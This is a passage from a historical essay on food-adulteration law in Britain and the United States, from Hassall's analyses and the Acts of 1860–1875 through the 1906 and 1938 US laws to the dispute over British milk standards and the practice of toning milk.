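The results are open to question because Hassall did nearly all the work and there was no referee laboratory to repeat it. Clayton, a public analyst who dedicated his book to Hassall, defends them on the grounds that no seller ever won a case against the journal. Wakley was printing the names of tradesmen who could sue him for libel, and several sent lawyers' letters, so this is good evidence that the individual findings were sound. It is weaker evidence about how common adulteration was, because Hassall did not choose shops at random. Clayton also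 thinks the reports had begun to reform the trade by 1857, when Hassall tested bread and oatmeal from Edinburgh and found nothing wrong, but Hassall had no earlier Edinburgh samples for comparison.

The reports led the House of Commons to appoint a Select Committee in 1855, chaired by William Scholefield, an MP for Birmingham, with Hassall as its chief scientific witness. It heard manufacturers and shopkeepers as well as chemists. An article of 1860 on The Victorian Web quotes its conclusion that "adulteration widely prevails". This episode supports the test-first view better than the events of 1820 do. Chemists had been describing adulteration for decades, but Hassall's method allowed him to say what was in a named shop's coffee on a particular day, which politicians found much harder to ignore.

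### The Act of 1860

Hassall had told the committee that a law would need inspectors as well as analysts in the main towns, a central board of scientists to deal with London, regular published returns, and prison for a second offence. He also wanted anyone convicted to display the judgment in the shop window for up to a year. Parliament debated five bills after the committee reported and passed a much weaker one, which Scholefield had introduced as a private member.

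MPs had objected to an earlier version of the bill in 1859 because it would give analysts "a very arbitrary power", in the words of one speech in Hansard. Hansard also records that in March 1860 Sir George Lewis, the Home Secretary, asked what would count as adulterated, or as not pure, a more difficult question that the Act did not answer.

The Act created two offences, according to the Wellcome Library's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster*: selling food that the seller knew contained something injurious to health, and selling adulterated food "as pure or unadulterated". The maximum penalty was £5. An analyst's certificate was sufficient evidence if nobody contradicted it.

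The Act's main defect was that it gave no official the job of collecting samples. A case began only if a customer took the food to the analyst and paid a fee of between two shillings and sixpence and ten shillings and sixpence, according to the Wellcome Library report. The poor bought milk a farthing's worth at a time, so even the lowest fee would have bought 120 helpings. Customers could recover the fee as costs if the case succeeded, but they first had to suspect the milk, and most could not tell whether it was adulterated.

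Local authorities did not have to appoint an analyst either. The St James's report prints this clause with the word "shall" but describes it as giving local bodies a "power", and Scholefield told the Commons that his Bill would "enable" corporations to make appointments (Hansard). Atkins counts only seven public analysts in the United Kingdom over the next twelve years, and says that few of them were active. Belgium's law of 1856 had a similar weakness, since no official body existed to prove the offence (Deelstra, Thorburn Burns and Walker, 2014, *The adulteration of food, lessons from the past*).

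Dublin was the exception. The city appointed Charles Cameron medical officer of health and public analyst in 1862. Over the next decade his department took more than five times as many milk samples as the rest of the United Kingdom combined, and only he obtained many convictions.

Dublin differed because Cameron's department went out and collected samples, while other analysts waited for customers to bring them. Dublin had the same Act as everywhere else and no better chemistry. One man was both medical officer and analyst there, but that was also true at St James's, so it can't explain the difference. The Act didn't stop officials from buying milk as ordinary customers, and Dublin presumably relied on this.

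So the Act failed mainly for lack of powers, which the test-first view would not have predicted. Analysts could already detect chicory in coffee and copper in pickles. In 1861 an assistant at the Inland Revenue's laboratory in Somerset House drew the cells of coffee and chicory as a guide to finding adulteration, and the Science Museum Group's *Coffee and Chicory* preserves a copy. But Dublin's determined authority managed without special powers, so unwillingness must explain part of the failure elsewhere. Town councils had to pay for analysts, and some councillors were shopkeepers. In 1875 an MP named Sandford told the Commons that councillors in certain small boroughs were "the very worst sinners" in adulteration, though Hansard records cries of "No, no!" in response.

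The Act was nearly useless for twelve years, which is also a problem for the rule-first view. It relied on individual customers to request tests and charged them for testing.

### The Acts of 1872 and 1875

The Act of 1872 let local inspectors take samples, raised the penalties and extended the law to drugs. Within two months, the London parish of Clerkenwell decided to pay an analyst £100 a year instead of a fee for each sample, and gave one of its sanitary inspectors the job of collecting samples, as the Wellcome Library's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Clerkenwell* describes. The analyst no longer depended on customers willing to pay for tests.

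Complaints followed quickly, and a new Select Committee looked into them in 1874. Some complaints were that genuine milk could fail the standards certain analysts used. Atkins writes that magistrates also sometimes convicted shopkeepers for milk that a farmer or wholesaler had watered before it reached them.

These shopkeepers' convictions are a little puzzling, because Atkins also says that under this Act the prosecution had to prove that the seller had adulterated the food deliberately. Perhaps some magistrates accepted the analyst's certificate as proof, while others asked for more. The Act's wording was too hard on some honest sellers and also made it difficult to convict dishonest ones.

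Standards became a problem because inspectors were now looking for a different kind of adulteration. An analyst who recognises a piece of chicory root in coffee has found the offence, because coffee contains none unless somebody puts it there. But all milk contains water, so the analyst needs an agreed limit to judge whether more has been added, and in 1872 neither Parliament nor the profession had set one.

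Sandford blamed the analysts, and told the Commons that their incompetence was one of the strongest points in the committee's evidence. Some probably were incompetent, but better chemists would still have had no agreed limit to apply.

In 1874 the analysts founded the Society of Public Analysts to fix this, and within about a year it had agreed on shared minimum figures for milk. This is the best evidence in the British story for the rule-first view. Microscopes had existed for two centuries and chemical tests for decades, but neither had led to a profession or a shared limit. The profession and the limit both came within three years of an Act that gave analysts a steady supply of samples.

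The 1875 Act repealed the earlier ones and started again. The table compares the three.

| | 1860 | 1872 | 1875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main offence** | Knowingly selling injurious food, or selling adulterated food as pure | Selling adulterated food, with deliberate intent for the prosecution to prove | Selling food "not of the nature, substance, and quality" the buyer demanded |
| **Who could start a case** | A customer who paid the analyst | Customers and local inspectors | Customers, inspectors, medical officers and police constables |
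| **Appointing an analyst** | Optional | "Quasi-compulsory" | Optional unless central government required it |
| **Disputed results** | No named referee | No named referee | Somerset House |
| **Maximum fine for ordinary adulteration** | £5 | £20 | £20 |
| **Numerical limit for any food** | None | None | None |

The definition of the new offence left out the seller's knowledge, so a grocer who sold watered milk was guilty even if he did not know it was watered. To soften this, the Act discharged a seller who had bought the food with a written warranty, had no reason to doubt it, and had sold the food in the same state. Ignorance remained a defence only to the separate, more serious offence of selling injurious food, which carried a fine of up to £50, and only if the seller could not reasonably have found out. The Act also let sellers label a harmless mixture as mixed, much as the Treasury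 had done for chicory in 1853, provided the mixing was not meant to add bulk or hide poor quality.

Several less prominent clauses of the Act, as given in the Irish Statute Book, made sampling work. A shopkeeper who refused to sell to an inspector faced a fine of up to £10. When an official brought the case, the fine went towards the cost of enforcing the Act. Analysts had to report every quarter on what they had tested, and nobody in the local food or drug trade could become an analyst.

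Sources disagree about which Act forced local authorities to appoint an analyst. Atkins dates the duty to 1875. George Sclater-Booth, the minister who introduced that year's Bill, said that the 1872 Act had already made appointments "quasi-compulsory", according to Hansard. Neither Act automatically obliged every authority to appoint one. Under the 1875 Act, authorities "may" appoint an analyst, and "shall" do so when the Local Government Board, the department that supervised them, requires it.

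Parliament still set no numerical limits for milk or anything else. Instead it made the laboratory at Somerset House the final referee in disputes, because the government already had chemists there. The excise had set up the laboratory in 1842 to test tobacco. The Society of Public Analysts disliked the arrangement from the start. Its members had just agreed on their own limits, but the government chemists made more allowance for naturally thin milk, so the two sides were soon contradicting each other in court.

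Early in that dispute, a gap in the Act's wording nearly made it unenforceable. An offence had to be "to the prejudice of the purchaser", and early in 1878 MPs heard that five Scottish judges had ruled that this did not cover inspectors. The judges reasoned that an inspector who buys milk to have it analysed gets what he wanted, so bad milk does not prejudice him. On that reading almost no official sample could lead to a conviction, and the MP who raised the matter, as recorded in Hansard, feared that the Act would become "a dead letter". Parliament changed the wording in the *Sale of Food and Drugs Act Amendment Act, 1879* (Irish Statute Book), which also stopped defendants from arguing that food had to be defective in nature, substance and quality together.

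## The United States from 1879 to 1938: what set the date of the food law and what it could enforce

In 1879, the year Parliament corrected the wording of Britain's food law, Hendrick B. Wright introduced a broad food bill in the US Congress, according to the encyclopedia article *Pure Food and Drug Movement*. A bill of 1881 drew partly on British law. According to Young's *The Long Struggle for the Law*, a wholesale grocer offered a prize for the best draft, and an English food analyst won it by adapting the Act of 1875 to American conditions. But Congress passed no general food law until the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which came 46 years after Britain's first (Library of Congress, 2024).

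If chemistry had set the date, the gap should have been much shorter, because Americans could use the same methods as the British.

### Chemists without a federal law

American government chemists founded the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists in 1884 to agree on standard methods for analysing fertiliser, according to Iowa State University's *AOAC International Records*. Pohland (2002), in *Validated Analytical Methods*, gives the date as 1886. Harvey Wiley, who had become chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883, turned the department's laboratory towards food. From 1887 his office published studies of adulteration, and its Bulletin 13 covered nearly every class of food. Another government chemist, J. P. Battershall, also published *Food Adulteration and Its Detection* in 1887.

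Wiley's office also paid for a popular summary, Wedderburn's *Special Report on the Extent and Character of Food Adulterations* (1892). It estimated that at least 15 per cent of the nation's food was adulterated, while a trade paper, the *American Grocer*, put the figure at 2 per cent. Nobody had sampled the whole country, so neither estimate is very reliable. The report also concluded that most adulteration was fraudulent rather than dangerous, which did not help anyone who wanted to alarm Congress.

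Several states were already enforcing food laws. In Massachusetts the share of adulterated samples fell from over 60 per cent in 1881 to 36.9 per cent in 1886, though this may partly reflect what inspectors chose to buy. Collecting and analysing a sample cost $1.79 on average, so a state could run a working laboratory cheaply twenty years before the federal Act.

The states could not fully regulate food on their own. Nearly all of them passed a food law between 1880 and 1900, but Law and Libecap report that only half of these laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency. States also had little power over goods that arrived from elsewhere in an "original and unbroken package". Wedderburn mentions a dealer in Fall River, Massachusetts, charged with selling adulterated maple syrup that had come from Vermont in such a package. Manufacturers also complained that they had to follow a different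 law in each state.

In *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, Marc Law (2003) compares two explanations for why the states passed these laws. One is that makers of traditional foods wanted to keep out cheaper substitutes. The other is that buyers could not tell what they were getting and wanted the law to make sellers disclose it. Using sources that include the federal censuses, a 1904 survey of retail food prices and the Senate's reports on adulteration, Law finds that the evidence fits the second explanation better. The content of the laws also supports it, since they generally required sellers to declare mixtures and impurities on the label, which allowed cheaper substitutes to stay on sale. Dairy farmers who wanted protection from margarine obtained separate laws that taxed, restricted or banned it, including a federal tax in 1886. The two motives can overlap, though, because accurate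 labeling can ruin a product that sold well when it was mislabeled.

Between January 1879 and June 1906, meanwhile, Congress enacted only eight of 190 measures to protect buyers of food and drugs, according to a count that Regier repeats in *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation* (1933). Another 141 were never heard of again after their introduction. In 1892 the Senate passed a general bill, but the makers of cottonseed oil, which was being added to lard, had enough allies in the House to block it. Producers of cream of tartar baking powder fought producers of alum baking powder, and by 1900 any wording would have offended one side or the other. Distillers of "straight" whiskey, aged in barrels, fought the "rectifiers", who flavoured plain alcohol to taste like it. The makers of patent medicines, branded remedies with secret recipes, opposed any bill that covered their products.

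Regier sorts the opponents into those who thought food was a matter for the states, those who did not take the problem seriously, and those who profited from the frauds. None of these groups needed the argument Sir Charles Wood had made about chicory, that chemists lacked a test. The toxicology was weak, since scientists disagreed in the hearings about whether preservatives and alum were harmful, but a law requiring honest labels did not have to wait for them to agree.

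### What changed between 1903 and 1906

In 1902 Wiley began feeding common preservatives to young men who worked for the department, to see whether the chemicals harmed them. Newspapers called the volunteers the "poison squad", and the trials were a great success as publicity. Regier writes that the trials, which ran for five years, proved the preservatives harmful. But on the advice of a board of outside chemists, the government later allowed small amounts of several substances that Wiley wanted to keep out of food, including benzoate of soda and sulphur dioxide.

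The press campaign against patent medicines began in October 1905, when *Collier's Weekly* started printing articles by the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams. Adams compared chemical analyses of the medicines with the claims on their labels. Liquozone, advertised for 37 kinds of disease, was nearly 99 per cent water with a little acid. Peruna was 28 per cent alcohol, cost eight and a half cents to make and sold for a dollar. Newspapers had been slow to report this because they got part of their income from medicine advertising. The head of the manufacturers' association had put a clause in his contracts that cancelled the advertising if the newspaper's state banned the medicines.

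Law and Libecap tried to measure the campaign's effect on Senate votes, but found only two usable recorded votes. In March 1903 the Senate voted on whether to take up a food and drug bill very similar to the later Act, and on 21 February 1906 it voted on the Act itself. For each senator's state, they collected patent medicine output per head, the number of doctors, the presence of straight or rectified whiskey and of large food firms, and the dues residents paid to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, a reform group that supported the law. They also included each senator's party and general ideology. They used probit regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each factor changed the probability of a yes vote when the others stayed the same.

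The table converts their main results into percentage points. For medicines and dues, it shows the effect of a state being one standard deviation (a typical distance) above the average. An asterisk marks an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect for Republicans met that standard only under a lenient test.

| Factor | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Large patent medicine industry | −12* | −3 |
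| State made rectified whiskey | −13* | −2 |
| State made straight whiskey | +42* | +39* |
| High temperance union dues | +5 | +15* |
| Senator was a Republican | +10 | +38* |

In 1903 the trades that expected to lose from the bill seem to have kept their senators from supporting it. By 1906 their influence had faded and the reformers' had grown. Law and Libecap conclude that the journalists broke the deadlock by making it politically damaging to keep protecting these trades. The straight whiskey distillers, who expected to gain from the bill, had influence in both years.

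These numbers have several weaknesses. The Senate passed the Act by 63 votes to 4, with 22 senators not voting. Law and Libecap give the share in favour as 71 per cent, which is 63 out of 89, so they evidently grouped the absent senators with the opponents. The 1906 column therefore mostly compares senators who voted yes with senators who did not vote, some of whom may have been ill or travelling. The margins of error are also wide enough that the changes for medicines and temperance dues could be partly chance, and a vote to take up a bill is not quite the same as a vote to pass it. The statistics are best read as agreeing with the other evidence, which is strong.

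Adams's articles and President Theodore Roosevelt's request to Congress for a food law in December 1905 fit the timing of the Senate vote better than Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which Hutt credits with triggering the Act. Sinclair's novel, which described filth in Chicago's meat plants, came out as a book in February 1906, the month of the vote. It probably mattered more in the House, whose leaders took no action on the bill for four months. By June the sale of meat had fallen by half, and Roosevelt called in the Speaker and insisted on a vote. The House passed its version by 241 to 17, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 30 June.

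Politics, with the help of two scandals, decided that the Act would come in 1906. Nothing comparable had happened in the laboratory. The chemist who analysed Peruna in 1905 was looking for alcohol, which chemists already knew how to detect. Chemistry had made the law conceivable, because without analyses Adams would have had little to print and officials could not have enforced it. As early as 1885 a congressman had argued that detecting food fraud required "scientific inspection". But chemistry had already made a law conceivable by 1892, when the cottonseed interest defeated the bill.

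### Wiley and the whiskey trade

In a stronger version of the interests view, the scandals were a cover. Coppin and High argue that Wiley secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from the law, and afterwards used it to reward them and punish his opponents.

Whiskey is their strongest example. Supporters of the law had said that rectifiers put poison in their product, but once the Act was in force, the dispute was mostly about the name. Wiley ruled that only straight whiskey could be called whiskey, which would have stopped the rectifiers from using the word, though their products made up between 50 and 90 per cent of the market. After legal challenges, President William Howard Taft settled the matter in 1909 by letting the rectifiers sell "blended whiskey".

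In a chapter of *Essays on the Political Economy of Regulation* (Scheck 2024), Scheck and Daniel Smith examined claims that rectifiers put poison in whiskey. They gathered chemical tests of whiskey, recipes from trade handbooks and newspaper reports of poisonings from 1850 to 1906. They found that rectifiers seldom used poisons, and that most of the poisons that did turn up were either not fully understood to be dangerous at the time or wanted by buyers in illegal markets. Scheck takes this as support for Coppin and High.

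It is good evidence against the health argument but is less relevant to deception. A buyer who pays for whiskey aged in a barrel and gets flavoured alcohol has lost money even if the drink is harmless. Most adulteration was of this kind, as Wiley's own office had reported in 1892. A label reading "blended" is enough to prevent that loss, so Wiley's ruling went further than it needed to.

Law and Libecap accept that Wiley's enforcement favoured the straight whiskey distillers and the food firms that did without preservatives, but they argue that the favours did not last. Roosevelt's administration set up two boards to restrain Wiley, a three-man panel on which the other two members could outvote him and the group of outside chemists who disagreed with him about preservatives. Wiley resigned in 1912, and his successors were mostly career officials without close ties to any trade. The firms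 that had hoped to gain from the Act never controlled the agency for long. So Coppin and High explain part of why the Act passed and how Wiley enforced it, but not the quarter-century of enforcement after he left.

### Claims that chemists could check

The Act banned interstate trade in food and drugs that were adulterated or "misbranded", meaning that their labels were false or misleading. Officials could seize the goods or prosecute the shipper. How well this worked depended heavily on what the label claimed.

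Some claims were easy to check. Makers had to declare alcohol, opium, cocaine and several other dangerous drugs on medicine labels, and a chemist could test for them. Any weight printed on a package of food had to be correct, which an inspector could check with only a scale, and an amendment later made stating the weight compulsory. One firm labelled 95 barrels of vinegar as made from "selected apples", but the government said it had used dried ones. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which overturned a lower court's ruling for the firm.

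Better methods could also make a vague ban enforceable. The Act prohibited food made from decomposed material, but rotten tomatoes no longer look rotten once they are made into ketchup. Burton Howard, who ran the bureau's microscope laboratory, developed a way to measure mould in ketchup. FDA's *Part I: The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement* calls the method indispensable for proving adulteration in court. This is what the test-first view predicts, although the Act gave Howard a reason to measure mould.

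In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), however, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the law's ban on false statements did not cover claims about medical effects. Johnson had shipped tablets and bottles from Missouri as "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", and the government charged that he knew they were worthless. The majority assumed that the labels were false but still ruled for him. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes read the ban as covering only what a product was, possibly including its strength and purity. One of his reasons was that Congress had given a bureau of chemistry the job of identifying misbranded goods, which he considered natural for questions about ingredients but "hardly so as to medical effects". He also doubted that Congress wanted to set standards on matters where "opinions are far apart".

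Here the limits of a test directly shaped the law, because Holmes looked at the kind of laboratory Congress had chosen and inferred from it which kind of false claim Congress had meant to punish.

Charles Evans Hughes, dissenting with two other justices, wrote that Congress had considered wording limited to ingredients and then broadened it. He agreed that a court should acquit when doctors honestly differed, but argued that some remedies were worthless by anyone's judgment and that calling them cures was plainly false. He also listed cases the government had already won, including those against a "pneumonia cure" and a "Sure Thing Tonic". In nearly thirty cases the sellers had pleaded guilty or put up no defence. Hughes's argument is a good answer to Holmes, because officials could prosecute the most absurd claims even though chemists could not have tested most medical claims.

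Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned curative claims that were "false and fraudulent". In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that the offence required an intent to deceive as well as a false claim. A chemist could show that a cancer cure was mostly water, and a doctor could testify that water does not cure cancer, but the seller could still say that he believed in it, and no assay could disprove that. The bureau lost several cases against outrageous products. Although it seized more of them in the 1920s and 1930s, the trade in such cures, which had done most to provoke the Act, largely escaped it.

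### Food without a legal standard

For most drugs in regular medical use, the Act adopted the standards of purity in two professional handbooks, the *United States Pharmacopoeia* and the *National Formulary*. A drug had to meet them or state on its label how it differed. The Act set no such standards for food. Wedderburn had warned in 1892 that nobody can define an adulterated food without first defining the pure one, and the bureau had been drafting food standards with outside experts since 1903. The House version of the 1906 bill provided for official food standards, but negotiators removed the provision when they reconciled the bill with the Senate's.

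This was deliberate. Senator Weldon Heyburn, who had managed the bill, recalled in 1909 that the Senate had "absolutely refused" to set standards by legislation and wanted the courts to decide each case on its facts. The chemists had figures to offer, but Congress did not want to give officials the power to impose them.

*The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act* (Hayes and Ruff, 1933) describes the consequences. As with milk in Britain, a prosecutor had to persuade a court that a particular amount of water in oysters, or of moisture in oats, was too much. The department published its own standards, but these were only advisory, and courts differed over how much weight to give them. In 1908 a federal court in Ohio found a product misbranded, and in 1909 a federal court in Illinois found that the same product with the same label was not.

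Juries made the results harder to predict. In one batch of 174 published judgments from March 1933, 44 came from prosecutions. Only four defendants had pleaded not guilty, three of them went before a jury, and all three won. Three trials prove little, but a case from Buffalo suggests that concern for a company's owners could sway a jury. The jury there found for a local cannery whose cherries the government wanted to condemn. It then sent the judge a note that called the company careless or worse and explained that many of its shareholders were local farmers who would suffer if it lost.

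A legal limit would have taken part of this decision away from the jury. In 1930 Congress let the department set standards for most canned foods and required a special label on any that fell below them. The first court to consider one of these standards held it unconstitutional.

### Fines, warnings and help

Penalties were small even after a conviction. The maximum fine for a first offence was $200, and the average from 1907 to the middle of 1931 was under $66. Only two people seem to have gone to prison. The agency complained in 1931 that some firms treated the fines as "a license fee for doing an illegitimate business". At least six officials reviewed a case before it reached a court. The agency was also short of money for sampling. It estimated that testing every interstate shipment of flour and butter alone would cost more than its annual budget, then about a million dollars.

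The agency therefore concentrated on a few problems each year and usually warned a firm before prosecuting. Law (2006) argues in *How do Regulators Regulate?*, a study of enforcement from 1907 to 1938, that officials could do little to deter firms and so had to find another way to influence them. On Law's account, enforcement worked where the agency could offer firms a certificate of quality or technical help in improving their products in return for complying. For instance, a 1934 law let shrimp packers on the Gulf coast have officials supervise their production, and the cans then carried a stamp saying so. The agency's scientists also helped manufacturers improve canned goods, poultry products and food colourings.

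This fits neither the test-first view nor the interests view very well. The laboratory skill that could convict a canner turned out to be more useful for advising one. But the approach depended on firms that wanted a good reputation. The seller of a worthless cancer cure had no use for advice on quality and could not hope to get a government certificate. The firms that accepted help may also have been the most willing to improve without it, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the agency caused.

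By the early 1930s the agency, now called the Food and Drug Administration, wanted a new law. The patent medicine industry and its allies in Congress blocked one until 1937, when deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide made further delay impossible. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave officials authority over curative claims on drug labels, which closed most of the gap that *Johnson* had opened. It also provided for binding standards of identity, which specify what a food must contain to be sold under a given name. Gordon (2015) considers these standards the Act's most notable innovation. The negotiators had removed roughly the same provision in 1906.

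The rule for new drugs went further than anything in the earlier bills. A manufacturer now had to show the agency that a drug was safe before selling it. Law notes that Congress did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe. Thalidomide's problem was safety, but the scandal gave Congress the votes to address both safety and effectiveness.

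## Milk: how the limits of the test became the legal standard

Britain's general food law of 1875 and the US law of 1906 set no numerical limits for ordinary foods. Britain set limits for milk in 1901, after public analysts, government chemists and dairy companies had argued about the figures for more than 25 years. The limits covered fat and the other solids, the parts of milk these chemists had learned to measure.

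### What the lactometer missed

The lactometer, an early instrument for testing milk, went on sale in Liverpool in about 1800. It is a float marked with a scale, and it sinks deeper in less dense liquids. Atkins's *Laboratories, laws and the career of a commodity* gives the average specific gravity of cow's milk as 1.032, so milk weighs 3.2 per cent more than the same volume of water. Adding water lowers the figure.

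Cream makes the test unreliable because it is lighter than the rest of the milk. Skimming makes milk denser, and adding water can then bring the density back to normal. Suppose fully skimmed milk has a specific gravity of 1.036. A dairyman who mixes eight litres of it with one litre of water gets nine litres at 1.032, the normal reading for whole milk, although nearly all the fat has gone. Very creamy milk gives a low reading, as if someone had watered it. J. A. Wanklyn, a chemist who tested London's milk in the 1870s, wrote that hardly any instrument had "so utterly failed".

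The lactometer was quick, though, and officials kept using it to decide which samples to send for analysis. It is also much more useful alongside a fat test. Bailey, in *Farm And Garden Rule-Book*, explains that a chemist who knows both the density and the fat content can closely calculate the other solids.

### Measuring fat and the other solids

Milk consists of water, fat and "solids-not-fat", which are mainly protein, sugar and minerals. Skimming removes fat but hardly changes the percentage of other solids. Watering lowers the percentages of both in the same proportion. A chemist who measures the two separately can therefore tell one fraud from the other.

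Wanklyn's method, which dried the milk before extracting the fat, was the best available until about 1885, when chemists found that it underestimated the fat and overestimated the other solids. In the 1890s many laboratories used the American Babcock test, in which sulphuric acid dissolves everything except the fat. A centrifuge then separates the fat, and the chemist reads the percentage from marks on the neck of the bottle. Gerber's method, which was similar, eventually replaced it because the apparatus was more convenient. Both relied on accurately marked bottles, which the new National Physical Laboratory began checking in 1900.

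The amount of added water an analyst reports depends on what the analyst takes as normal milk. The City of London report for 1910 lists a sample with 8.24 per cent of solids other than fat. This is 3 per cent short of 8.5, the legal minimum by then, and the analyst reported 3 per cent of added water. If the milk had started at 9.0 per cent, more than 8 per cent of the sample was added water.

This partly explains why three analysts disagreed about the same milk sample in Westminster in 1897. Edmunds's *Report upon Milk Sample "No. 53" and The Prosecution thereon* gives the public analyst's side. The public analyst compared the sample's total solids, about 11 per cent, with the 12.5 per cent in good average milk, and certified 12 per cent of added water. According to the table in the Wellcome Library, the Government Laboratory, as referee, compared the sample's 8.2 per cent of solids other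 than fat with a standard of 8.5 and certified "not less than" 3 per cent. The seller's analyst also used 8.5, but his method counted more of the solids as fat, and he certified at least 9 per cent.

The magistrate fined the seller ten shillings, but the local authority had to pay its own costs because of the government's certificate. According to the report for Westminster, the High Court had held the year before that magistrates needed to know which standard an analyst had used. Edmunds complained that he had to write to the Government Laboratory several times to find out.

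### The quarrel over the limit

In 1874 and 1875 the Society of Public Analysts agreed on minimums for milk of 2.5 per cent fat and 9 per cent other solids. The government chemists at Somerset House, whom the 1875 Act had made referees, allowed for the thinner milk that cows give in the morning, just after calving or when fed on brewers' grains. Atkins reports that they disagreed with the public analysts in a quarter of the cases referred to them between 1875 and 1894. Stanziani and Atkins write in *From Laboratory Expertise to Litigation* that Somerset House prevailed in up to half of milk cases. In 1894 the editor of *Food and Sanitation* called the Somerset House chemists scientifically dead.

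Each side was trying to avoid a different mistake. James Bell, who ran the government's laboratory, had tested milk from 235 cows, each milked in front of a witness. Solids other than fat averaged 9.0 per cent but ranged from 8.0 to 11.27, and fat ranged from 1.92 to 6.87, according to the figures in the Wellcome Library. A limit of 9 per cent would condemn the genuine milk of many individual cows. Edmunds replied that if courts accepted the poorest cow as their standard, anyone could add 30 per cent of water to average milk without being caught. On Bell's figures, this is about right if a court looks only at total solids, but a court that looked separately at the solids other than fat would catch added water above about 12 per cent.

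Edmunds also pointed out that milk sold in Westminster came from whole herds, so one thin cow made little difference. This was a good argument for large suppliers, but farmers with only a cow or two also sent milk to the towns.

Most of the early evidence came from small herds that may not have been typical. That changed in 1881, when the Aylesbury Dairy Company, a large London firm, began analysing 10,000 to 20,000 samples a year, originally to check its suppliers. Its figures became the standard reference, though Atkins warns that the company bought only from well-run farms, and nobody knows which breeds they kept. Local authorities' samples had the opposite bias because inspectors looked for likely cheats, so ordinary shop milk was probably somewhere in between.

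The limits gradually converged:

| Who used the limit | Fat | Other solids |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Public Analysts, 1874–75 | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| The Society later | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Somerset House | 2.5% until 1894, 2.7% until 1899, then 3.0% | 8.5% in 1897 |
| New York State, 1884 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Large British dairy companies, 1880s and 1890s | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Sale of Milk Regulations, 1901 | 3.0% | 8.5% |

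An Act of 1899 had given the government power to set such limits, and a committee under Lord Wenlock recommended the figures. Atkins argues that the government adopted what the large dairy companies were already using. That is true of fat, but for other solids the government chose the lower figure that its own laboratory used. The companies could easily meet either limit. Aylesbury required 3.25 per cent fat from its farmers, and another large firm required 3.5. The interests view explains fairly well who supplied the data and whose opinions counted, but the big firms did not get a limit that would drive out smaller rivals, if they wanted one.

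The new figures were presumptive limits, so a court would presume milk below them to be adulterated unless the seller proved otherwise. One committee member, Barham, objected that presuming guilt was "contrary to the traditions of English law". A farmer could try to prove his innocence through an "appeal to the cow", in which officials tested milk taken directly from his herd. Barham doubted that this would help, because the test never came quickly enough and it was very hard to trace a churn back to particular cows. Local authorities had some discretion, and according to the *British Food Journal* (1905), the Board of Agriculture suggested that they first ask the seller for an explanation if nothing else pointed to fraud.

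### Trimming milk down to the limit

Suppose a farmer's milk naturally contains 3.7 per cent fat and 9.0 per cent other solids. The 9 kilograms of other solids in 100 kilograms of this milk are enough for 105.9 kilograms at the legal minimum of 8.5 per cent. The farmer can therefore add 5.9 kilograms of water and still pass, with added water making up 5.6 per cent of the mixture.

The fat limit gives him more room to cheat. He can skim off about 0.7 kilograms of fat, nearly a fifth of the total, and sell it as cream or butter. Or he can add 23 kilograms of separated milk, from which a machine has removed almost all the fat, and the mixture will contain 3.0 per cent fat. If he instead adds 16.5 kilograms of separated milk and 6.9 of water to his 100 kilograms, he has over 123 kilograms to sell, and it meets both limits.

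The trade called this "toning", and the government expected it from the start. According to Hansard, the minister told the Commons in August 1901 that he wanted to stop people reducing milk to the limit if it was "naturally above it". An MP had suggested requiring separated milk to contain a tracer, a harmless substance that chemists could easily detect. The minister answered that this would need a new law.

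By 1908 a firm of milk contractors was telling the Local Government Board that farmers in the south and west of England were systematically toning milk before sending it to London. In December the firm took surprise samples from nine farmers and found an average of 4.08 per cent fat.

In March 1902 the milk arriving at the City of London's railway stations averaged 4 per cent fat, and City officials found no sample near the limit. In 1910 a set of 48 samples, many of them from June, averaged 3.17 per cent. At least three contained exactly 3.00 per cent fat, and one of these also had exactly 8.50 per cent of other solids. The season probably explains little of the difference, since Birmingham's milk was almost equally rich in the first and second quarters of 1894 to 1899. Solids other than fat averaged 8.79 per cent in both years, which suggests that people were removing cream or adding separated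 milk, because watering would have lowered these solids too.

Another London Medical Officer of Health (1910) reported that 17 of the 36 milks condemned that year missed the limit by no more than 4 per cent. Some of these sellers may have aimed for the limit and misjudged it, while others may have had cows that gave poor milk.

In Islington a well-known milk trader testified that nearly all dealers added separated milk and that he saw no harm in it, according to the Metropolitan Borough of Islington's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health* (1908). The borough's health officer wanted the law to compare each seller's milk with the average of what the seller had received that day. This would have removed the incentive to trim rich milk, but inspectors would have had to test every delivery. Harris (1909), in *Fifty-fourth annual report on the health and sanitary condition*, called the 3 per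 cent limit "an immoral regulation" because it tempted sellers. He asked for labelled churns, which 16 American states already required, and for registers showing where separated milk went. The registers would have let inspectors use records to check what the laboratory could not detect.

After the First World War, Parliament made it an offence to add any separated milk to whole milk, according to a later City of London report. But a fat test still could not distinguish the mixture from the milk of a thin cow, so inspectors needed other evidence to prove the addition. Since 1993 the law has instead allowed dairies to adjust whole milk mechanically to a minimum of 3.5 per cent fat.

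### Did the law work?

Atkins compiled the official results from 1877 to 1914. The table gives the percentage of milk samples that analysts reported as adulterated and the number of samples officials took.

| | 1878–81 | 1889–91 | 1899–1901 | 1909–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **London** | 24.9% | 22.2% | 14.9% | 9.8% |
| **Counties outside London** | 18.5% (all provinces) | 11.9% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
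| **Largest provincial boroughs** | (included above) | 8.5% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| **Other boroughs** | (included above) | 10.2% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| **England and Wales** | 20.2% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| **Samples a year per 10,000 people, England and Wales** | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 13.4 |

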